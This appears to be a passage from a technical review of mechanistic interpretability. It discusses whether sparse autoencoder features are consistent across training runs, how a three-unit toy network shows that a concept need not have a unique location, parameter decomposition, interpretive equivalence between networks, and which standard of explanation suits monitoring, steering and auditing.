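Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced the effect in synthetic data with 100 known features in 32 dimensions. Eighty pointed in unrelated directions and 20 lay in a single plane. Eight features were active at a time. SAEs recovered the 80 almost perfectly with every seed. The other 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time, although the runs agreed much better on the subspace those features occupied. The uniqueness theorem does not guarantee recovery in this case. With eight active features, it requires every set of 16 directions to be linearly independent, but any three directions in a plane are dependent.

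In GPT-2, the unstable latents also spanned a similar subspace from run to run. Its effective dimension was about 60% of the full space, compared with about 80% for the stable latents, so it was far larger than a single plane. It could still consist of many planes, but the measurement doesn't show that. Gerasimov and colleagues say their evidence supports a possible mechanism but doesn't prove that it produces every unstable latent.

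### Is a consistent dictionary a true one?

Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that researchers should routinely measure consistency and choose methods that improve it. They report a score of 0.80 for TopK SAEs on a language model's activations, which is an average similarity between matched latents, not the proportion that matched. On synthetic data with a known true dictionary, the score was a good indicator of how well the SAE had recovered that dictionary.

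There are several ways to raise consistency. Gerasimov and colleagues review methods that tie each direction to typical data points, train on text that the model itself generated, or force the latents into a fixed order of importance. The choice of sparsity mechanism also makes a large difference, as their comparison on GPT-2 shows:

| Type of SAE | Active latents | Variance explained | Stable latents | Unstable latents |
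|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| TopK | 80 | 90.2% | 49.9% | 11.8% |
| JumpReLU (learned thresholds) | 93 | 90.2% | 60.2% | 3.8% |

The ReLU version is by far the most consistent and also gives the worst reconstruction. Greater consistency doesn't always mean worse reconstruction, since JumpReLU explains as much variance as the second TopK version with a third as many unstable latents. But the table makes it hard to treat consistency as a measure of truth, because that would mean preferring the dictionary that leaves the most variance unexplained.

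A method can give consistent results that are wrong. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds perpendicular directions along which the data vary most, and it normally gives the same answer each time it is run on the same data. If the true factors lie 60 degrees apart, at least one of those directions must be wrong. Similarly, training might produce the nine colour-and-shape combinations from every seed, because the sparsity penalty favours the same solution each time. The synthetic test doesn't rule this out, because its data were generated from a true sparse dictionary.

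Changing the training text is a better test than changing the seed. When Peng and colleagues trained dictionaries on different collections of text, 26–59% of the SAE directions matched across collections, compared with a median of 1% for PCA. So PCA's perfect consistency on one dataset reflected the dataset more than the model, while a good part of the SAE dictionaries did not depend on the choice of text.

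Gerasimov and colleagues also trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, and most of the stable latents disappeared. Automatically generated descriptions of the latents still scored well, so measuring consistency revealed a failure that interpretability scores had missed. A latent that fails to reappear is therefore a poor basis for claiming where a concept is located. Reappearance is a useful test, but it concerns how best to summarise the activations, and the network may not use that summary. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, recommends presenting SAE features as "one valid approximate decomposition" and testing by intervention whether each feature is necessary and sufficient for its concept.

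## Criteria that could fix a location

Showing that a feature is both necessary and sufficient for a concept may not identify a unique location. For example, the three-unit network turns a number x into the activation h = x(1, 0, 1) and outputs (0, 2, 1)·h = x. It writes x along w₁ = (1, 0, 1) and reads it along w₂ = (0, 2, 1). Patching along a unit-length direction d has (d·w₁)(d·w₂) times the effect of changing the input, and this factor is exactly 1 for infinitely many directions.

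### Three criteria and three winners

We can try to narrow down these locations with a further criterion. The table shows what each of three reasonable criteria selects, and the activation we get when we patch a run on x = 1 with values from a run on x = 5.

| Criterion | Selected direction | Patched activation |
|---|---|---|
| The location must be a single unit | (0, 0, 1) | (1, 0, 5) |
| The network must be able to reach the patched activation | (1, 0, 1)/√2 | (5, 0, 5) |
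| The location must be the direction to which the output responds | (0, 2, 1)/√5 | (1, 1.6, 1.8) |

The first criterion selects unit 3, because patching either of the other units has no effect. The second requires the patched activation to stay on the line x(1, 0, 1), so a patch that changes the activation can only move it along that line. The third selects the direction in which a small step changes the output most.

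All three patches give an output of 5, even though the last two directions are about 72 degrees apart. Patching along w₁/|w₁| has an effect of |w₁| × (w₁·w₂)/|w₁| = w₁·w₂, which is the effect of patching the whole activation. The same cancellation happens for w₂, so in any linear network with one input like this one, patching along either direction has exactly the same effect as patching the whole activation.

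Each criterion depends on an assumption. Preferring single units assumes that the unit axes are special, which is reasonable after a ReLU but much less so in a residual stream. The reachability criterion assumes that a concept is located where the input changes the activation. It is hard to apply exactly in a language model, because nobody can list all the activations the model could produce. The last criterion assumes that a concept is located where later computation responds to it, but in a non-linear network the direction that later computation responds to can differ from one input to the next.

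### Why necessity doesn't help

We can test whether a direction is necessary by patching everything *except* the reading along it. For unit 3, this gives (5, 0, 1), and the output stays at 1. So patching the rest of the activation without unit 3 can't change the answer.

But every direction on the curve passes the necessity test. In a linear network, the effects of patching one direction and patching the remainder add up to the effect of patching everything, which is 1 here. If the direction has an effect of 1, the remainder must have an effect of 0. The test excludes only directions that had already failed, such as the one with an effect of 2.08, whose remainder has an effect of −1.08.

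(The two tests can differ in a non-linear network, as they did when the output was the maximum of two units.)

More experiments wouldn't settle where x is located, because we already know every weight in this network. We still have to decide what "the location of x" means. It could mean the direction in which x is represented in the activation or the direction from which the output reads x, and in this network those directions are different.

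### Changing the coordinates

If we double the first unit's activation, the write direction becomes (2, 0, 1), while the readout weights can stay the same because the output ignores that unit. The direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 becomes (2, 1, 0)/√5, and its effect rises from exactly 1 to 4/√5 × 2/√5 = 1.6. The direction met the criterion only because of the scale on which we happened to measure the first unit.

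This rescaling doesn't change unit 3's score, but mixing the units can. If we add the third unit's value to the first, the write direction again becomes (2, 0, 1) and a step along unit 3 becomes a step along (1, 0, 1)/√2. Patching along that direction has an effect of 3/√2 × 1/√2 = 1.5.

We could therefore require a direction to keep its effect of 1 under every invertible linear change of coordinates A. If d transforms as a write direction, its effect in the new coordinates is

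(dᵀGw₁)(d·w₂) / (dᵀGd), where G = AᵀA.

This equals 1 for every possible G only if d is parallel to w₁. If d transforms as a read direction instead, the same argument leaves only w₂. Requiring independence from coordinates therefore reduces a whole curve of candidates to two, but gives no basis for choosing between them.

We don't have to choose, though. We can measure the change along w₂ and write it along w₁:

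h + (w₂·(h′ − h))w₁ = (1, 0, 1) + 4(1, 0, 1) = (5, 0, 5).

This patch produces the right output, leaves the network in a state it can reach, and gives the same result in any linear coordinate system. LEACE used a similar combination to erase a concept. However, the location is now a pair of directions rather than one, and both are hard to estimate in a real model. The write direction depends on which inputs we compare, and different later components may read the same concept along different directions.

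### Harding's conditions for representation

Philosophers of cognitive science have a fuller standard for saying that part of a system represents something. Harding, in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, turns it into three conditions on the activations at some point in a network:

- **Information:** the activations carry information about the property.
- **Use:** the network uses that information to perform its task.
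- **Misrepresentation:** the activations can, at least in principle, get the property wrong.

A successful probe is enough to show that information about a property is present. It is harder to test whether the network uses that information, because we don't know how the later layers decode the property, and Harding doesn't expect any single probe to match what they do. Harding therefore proposes intervening to make *every* plausible probe less certain about the property while leaving other information alone. If the network then does worse at its task, it was using the information. Harding suggests counting only probes that are linear and no larger than necessary, but leaves open the full list of plausible probes.

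The result depends heavily on which probes are on that list. Suppose x in the three-unit network is either −1 or +1. Setting unit 3 to zero leaves (x, 0, 0), so a probe on unit 1 predicts x with the same certainty as before and the intervention fails the criterion. Projecting out (0, 2, 1)/√5 also leaves x readable. Projecting out (1, 0, 1)/√2 leaves the zero vector, so if every linear probe counts, only the write direction meets the criterion. But if we count only probes that read the activation as the network's own output does, all three interventions qualify and the criterion doesn't fix a location.

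The misrepresentation condition adds something that patching tests usually lack, because it brings in the network's mistakes. In Harding's example, BERT wrongly judges "John danced waltzes across the room" to be ungrammatical, and someone suggests that it took "waltzes" for a verb. One location might hold the word's correct part of speech while another holds the model's own guess. They would agree on every sentence the model gets right, but only the second should read "verb" here. Errors can therefore separate candidates that correct answers can't. (This doesn't help in the three-unit network, where every candidate on the curve carries the same x.)

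In *Representation in large language models*, Yetman (2025) rejects the misrepresentation condition. A map of Toronto that shows the highways correctly and everything else wrongly works perfectly for someone who only drives on highways, so an inaccurate representation can explain success. Yetman also objects that Harding ties representation to a particular task. A map should help explain how someone gets from any point in the city to any other, and a network's representation should likewise matter for many tasks.

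The second objection is more useful for localisation. Testing a direction across several tasks is a stricter check than testing it on a single set of prompts, for the same reason that generalisation to new inputs is a good check on an alignment map. But neither philosopher offers a test for uniqueness, since two places in a network could both meet either set of conditions. Harding calls the three conditions building blocks for a theory, and Yetman gives conditions that are jointly sufficient.

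### From the weights that write to the weights that read

Another approach is to follow a concept through the weights. In the three-unit network, only unit 3 both receives x and passes it on, so tracing the weights unit by unit locates x there.

The result of tracing also depends on the axes. With the perpendicular axes that Wu and colleagues used, the same network has three active paths instead of one. Tracing is still useful for checking a candidate found by other means, such as the residual-stream direction for a name's position in GPT-2.

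Parameter decomposition aims to express a network's weights as a sum of simple pieces, only a few of which matter for any given input. A simple piece of a weight matrix has the form UVᵀ. It reads the activation along the direction V and writes the result along the direction U.

*Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) introduced the approach with larger components that could span the whole network. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey's *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) developed a version that needed less compute and was better at recovering known mechanisms in toy models. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) argues for working with weights on the grounds that training stores mechanisms there, whereas dictionaries of activations can split one feature into several and give no standard way to divide up the model.

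Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, applied the idea to a full language model with four layers and 67 million parameters. They trained the pieces to meet four requirements:

- The pieces add up to the original weights.
- As few as possible are needed for any input.
- For each input, removing the unneeded pieces *in any combination*, wholly or partly, leaves the output unchanged.
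- Each piece is as simple as possible.

The third requirement is stricter than the usual test of a circuit. In the toy network that outputs v₁ XOR v₂ XOR v₃ XOR v₄ XOR v₅, v₁ alone gives the right answer because the others cancel. If we also keep v₂ but not v₃, the answer is wrong, so v₁ alone fails the stricter test. Only the full set of five passes. Preferring the smallest circuit also gives a unique answer, but that answer is v₁, so two sensible criteria lead to different locations.

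The stricter test doesn't resolve genuine duplication. In the "A or B" network, keeping either one is enough whatever happens to the other, so requiring as few pieces as possible favours listing only one of them.

### How well parameter decomposition works

Bushnaq and colleagues split the model's 24 weight matrices (all except those that handle the vocabulary) into about 10,000 active pieces, of which an average of 205 mattered for each token. Many of the pieces had a recognisable role. But when the model ran on only the pieces marked as necessary, it predicted text about as well as the original had after 8–12% of its training. The requirement that unneeded pieces can be removed in any combination was also only partly met. Removing the most damaging combination found in a short search changed the output moderately, and removing the one found in a search 16 times as long changed it drastically.

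The decomposition varied between training runs. Bushnaq and colleagues matched each piece with its nearest counterpart from a run with another random seed. The average cosine similarity was 0.48 for write directions and 0.52 for read directions, compared with 0.13 for an untrained decomposition. For whole pieces, which have to match in both directions, it was 0.28. Transcoders, sparse dictionaries that imitate an MLP's computation, reached 0.81 with their usual training.

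Bushnaq and colleagues compared a small decomposition with one eight times as large and found that only 2.7% of the pieces had more than one match (a cosine above 0.5), compared with 57% for transcoders of two sizes. They take this as evidence against feature splitting, but the percentage could also be low because many pieces have no match at all.

Bushnaq and colleagues think there may be a whole space of equally good decompositions rather than a single right one, and the three-unit network shows how that could happen. We can treat its readout weights (0, 2, 1) as one piece or split them into (0, 0, 1) and (0, 2, 0). Unit 2 is always 0, so the piece (0, 2, 0) never affects the output. Both versions add up to the same weights and need one piece per input, but the output reads x along w₂ in the first and from unit 3 in the second. We therefore still have to choose where to locate x when we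 decompose weights instead of activations.

Restricting the decomposition to chosen inputs may make the result more stable. Vigouroux and Sharkey (2026), in *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*, decompose only the weights that matter for those inputs and put the rest into one catch-all component per matrix. They tried this on the same four-layer model with two prompts, "import numpy as" and "import pandas as", which Python programmers complete with "np" and "pd". Two random seeds gave strongly similar components, especially in their read directions. Of the 77 components found when they analysed the prompts together, 69 also appeared when they analysed them separately.

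They then tested the pieces with a kind of edit that was not part of the training. In a 12-layer model, they took two pairs of pieces, each with one specific to numpy and one specific to pandas, and swapped the write directions within each pair, adjusting only their scale. The model then completed "import numpy as" with "pd" and "import pandas as" with "np", and its other predictions hardly changed. This is better evidence of location than most successful edits provide, because the new directions came from the model itself and were not optimised to produce the new answers.

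It is still one easy example, a pair of short memorised phrases. Vigouroux and Sharkey also warn that if a model has redundant mechanisms, their method may keep some and hide the others in the catch-all component. Runs with two different seeds could then produce the same location, which would be real but incomplete.

### Reporting everything that passes

If no criterion is clearly right, a researcher can report the whole equivalence class or what its members share. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends listing tied circuits, and researchers could do the same for directions.

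The average of the class can be a poor summary of it, because the average can fail the test that every member passes. In the three-unit network, once we choose their signs consistently, all the passing directions lie between 36 and 46 degrees from their average direction, (0.44, 0.55, 0.71). That direction has an effect of 2.08, so it fails the test.

Taking the overlap of several circuits has a similar problem. In the "A or B" network, the circuit containing only A and the circuit containing only B have no node in common, although the concept is there. In the largest Pythia model, the connections shared by all the word-copying circuits were not enough to do the task.

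Often only a vaguer statement holds for every member of the class, such as "at least one of A and B carries X" or "this layer carries X". Such a statement doesn't depend on an arbitrary choice, but it is less useful, since an engineer who wants to edit X still has to find out whether A or B carries it. Listing the full class would help more, but nobody can do that for a large model. Repeated searches find only some of the members, so a reported class should come with a description of the search.

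### Interpretive equivalence

Researchers can also ask whether two networks run the same algorithm without locating it in either one. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, by Alan Sun and Mariya Toneva, calls this interpretive equivalence. Two interpretations are equivalent if they have the same implementations, meaning that they correctly describe the same networks. This definition covers whole families of circuits, so it doesn't matter that many circuits can implement the same algorithm.

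Their method doesn't require anyone to describe the algorithm. To compare networks 1 and 2:

1. Make a variant of network 1 by changing parts that its behaviour doesn't depend on, so that the algorithm stays the same.
2. Check whether network 1's activations are at least as similar to the variant's as to network 2's, where similarity means how well a linear map can turn one set into the other.
3. Do the same starting from network 2, and repeat with many variants.

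If both networks run the same algorithm, a network's own variant should be the closer one about half the time. The score is 1 when this happens exactly half the time and 0 when it always or never happens. For example, if its own variant is closer in 110 of 200 comparisons, the score is 0.9.

Sun and Toneva tested this on networks that check whether a list of ten numbers contains each of 1 to 10 exactly once. They designed six algorithms by hand, four based on sorting and two on counting, and built 100 networks for each. Networks with the same algorithm scored high. The score also reflected degrees of similarity between different algorithms, averaging 0.43 for networks with different sorting algorithms and 0.01 for a sorting network compared with a counting network.

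Earlier work had found that GPT-2 and Pythia models use different circuits for the indirect object task. The average scores were 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them. If this holds up, a researcher could study a small Pythia model and apply the interpretation to a much larger one.

The method still faces the problem of choosing a circuit. Sun and Toneva made variants of the language models by changing components that published circuits left out. If a circuit omits a backup component, changing that component may change the algorithm. The definition also depends on which mappings from networks to algorithms are allowed. With unrestricted mappings, almost any network implements almost any algorithm for its task, so the comparison becomes uninformative. Even a perfect score would not show where anything is located, because the two networks could implement the same algorithm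 in different places.

### Does there have to be one true account?

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes mechanistic interpretability as a kind of scientific realism, in the sense of a search for the one algorithm that the network really runs. The paper favours the pragmatic view that any explanation is acceptable if it helps people predict and control the network.

Méloux and colleagues compare this non-uniqueness to classical mechanics, where the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations use different terms but make identical predictions, and physicists use both. Méloux and colleagues also suggest that the dispute over "interpretability illusions" would be resolved if each side said what its explanation is for.

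The physics comparison fits the choice between describing the three-unit network with one active path or with three, because both describe the same weights, but it doesn't fit the circuits "A only" and "B only", which an experimenter can tell apart by holding one node at a fixed value. Like these circuits, many rival explanations in interpretability look equivalent only because nobody has yet run the experiment that would separate them, and a realist is right to ask for that experiment. The argument about illusions was also partly about facts, such as whether an MLP contributed anything to the task, and stating one's goals doesn't settle those.

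Joshi and colleagues warn that pragmatism can become an excuse for vagueness, with researchers claiming success on easy tests and avoiding harder questions about generalisation. They propose judging a representation by the interventions it supports and by what stays the same under them, rather than by whether it recovers the right axes. Pragmatic claims would then have a definite test that they could fail.

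In *The Multiplicity Problem in Interpreting Model Internals*, Srinivas suggests changing the networks instead, by adding constraints during training that make their internal features less arbitrary, as smoothness constraints already do for a model's gradients. We train models only on their outputs, so their internal features are largely arbitrary, and he considers it risky to rely on structure that training happened to leave behind. Which constraints would work for features is an open question, and the approach can't help anyone who has to explain an existing model.

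### Which standard for which use?

Someone who wants to predict or control a model can usually take the pragmatic view, but which direction to use still depends on their purpose. Suppose a fault in the three-unit network adds 0.5 to unit 2, which raises the output by 1. A monitor that reads w₂ detects the change, but one that reads unit 3 or w₁ does not. A monitor that must detect everything that affects the output should therefore use the read direction.

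For steering, the write direction is safer because moving the activation along w₁ changes units 1 and 3 together, as a real change in x would. If we changed unit 3 alone, the output we tested would look right, but if another component read unit 1, it would still use the old value of x.

Deleting a concept, or certifying that a model no longer has it, requires finding the whole equivalence class of locations, or at least searching thoroughly for backups. For these purposes, it hardly matters whether one of those locations is the "true" one.

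An explanation of why a model made a particular decision has to meet the realist's standard wherever rival accounts disagree about what affected that decision. If one circuit implies that an applicant's age affected the decision and another implies that it didn't, the investigator has to find an intervention that distinguishes them or report that the question is still open, even if both predict the model's answers equally well. If the rivals differ only in their coordinates, or in which of two identical copies they name, the investigator can pick either and say so.
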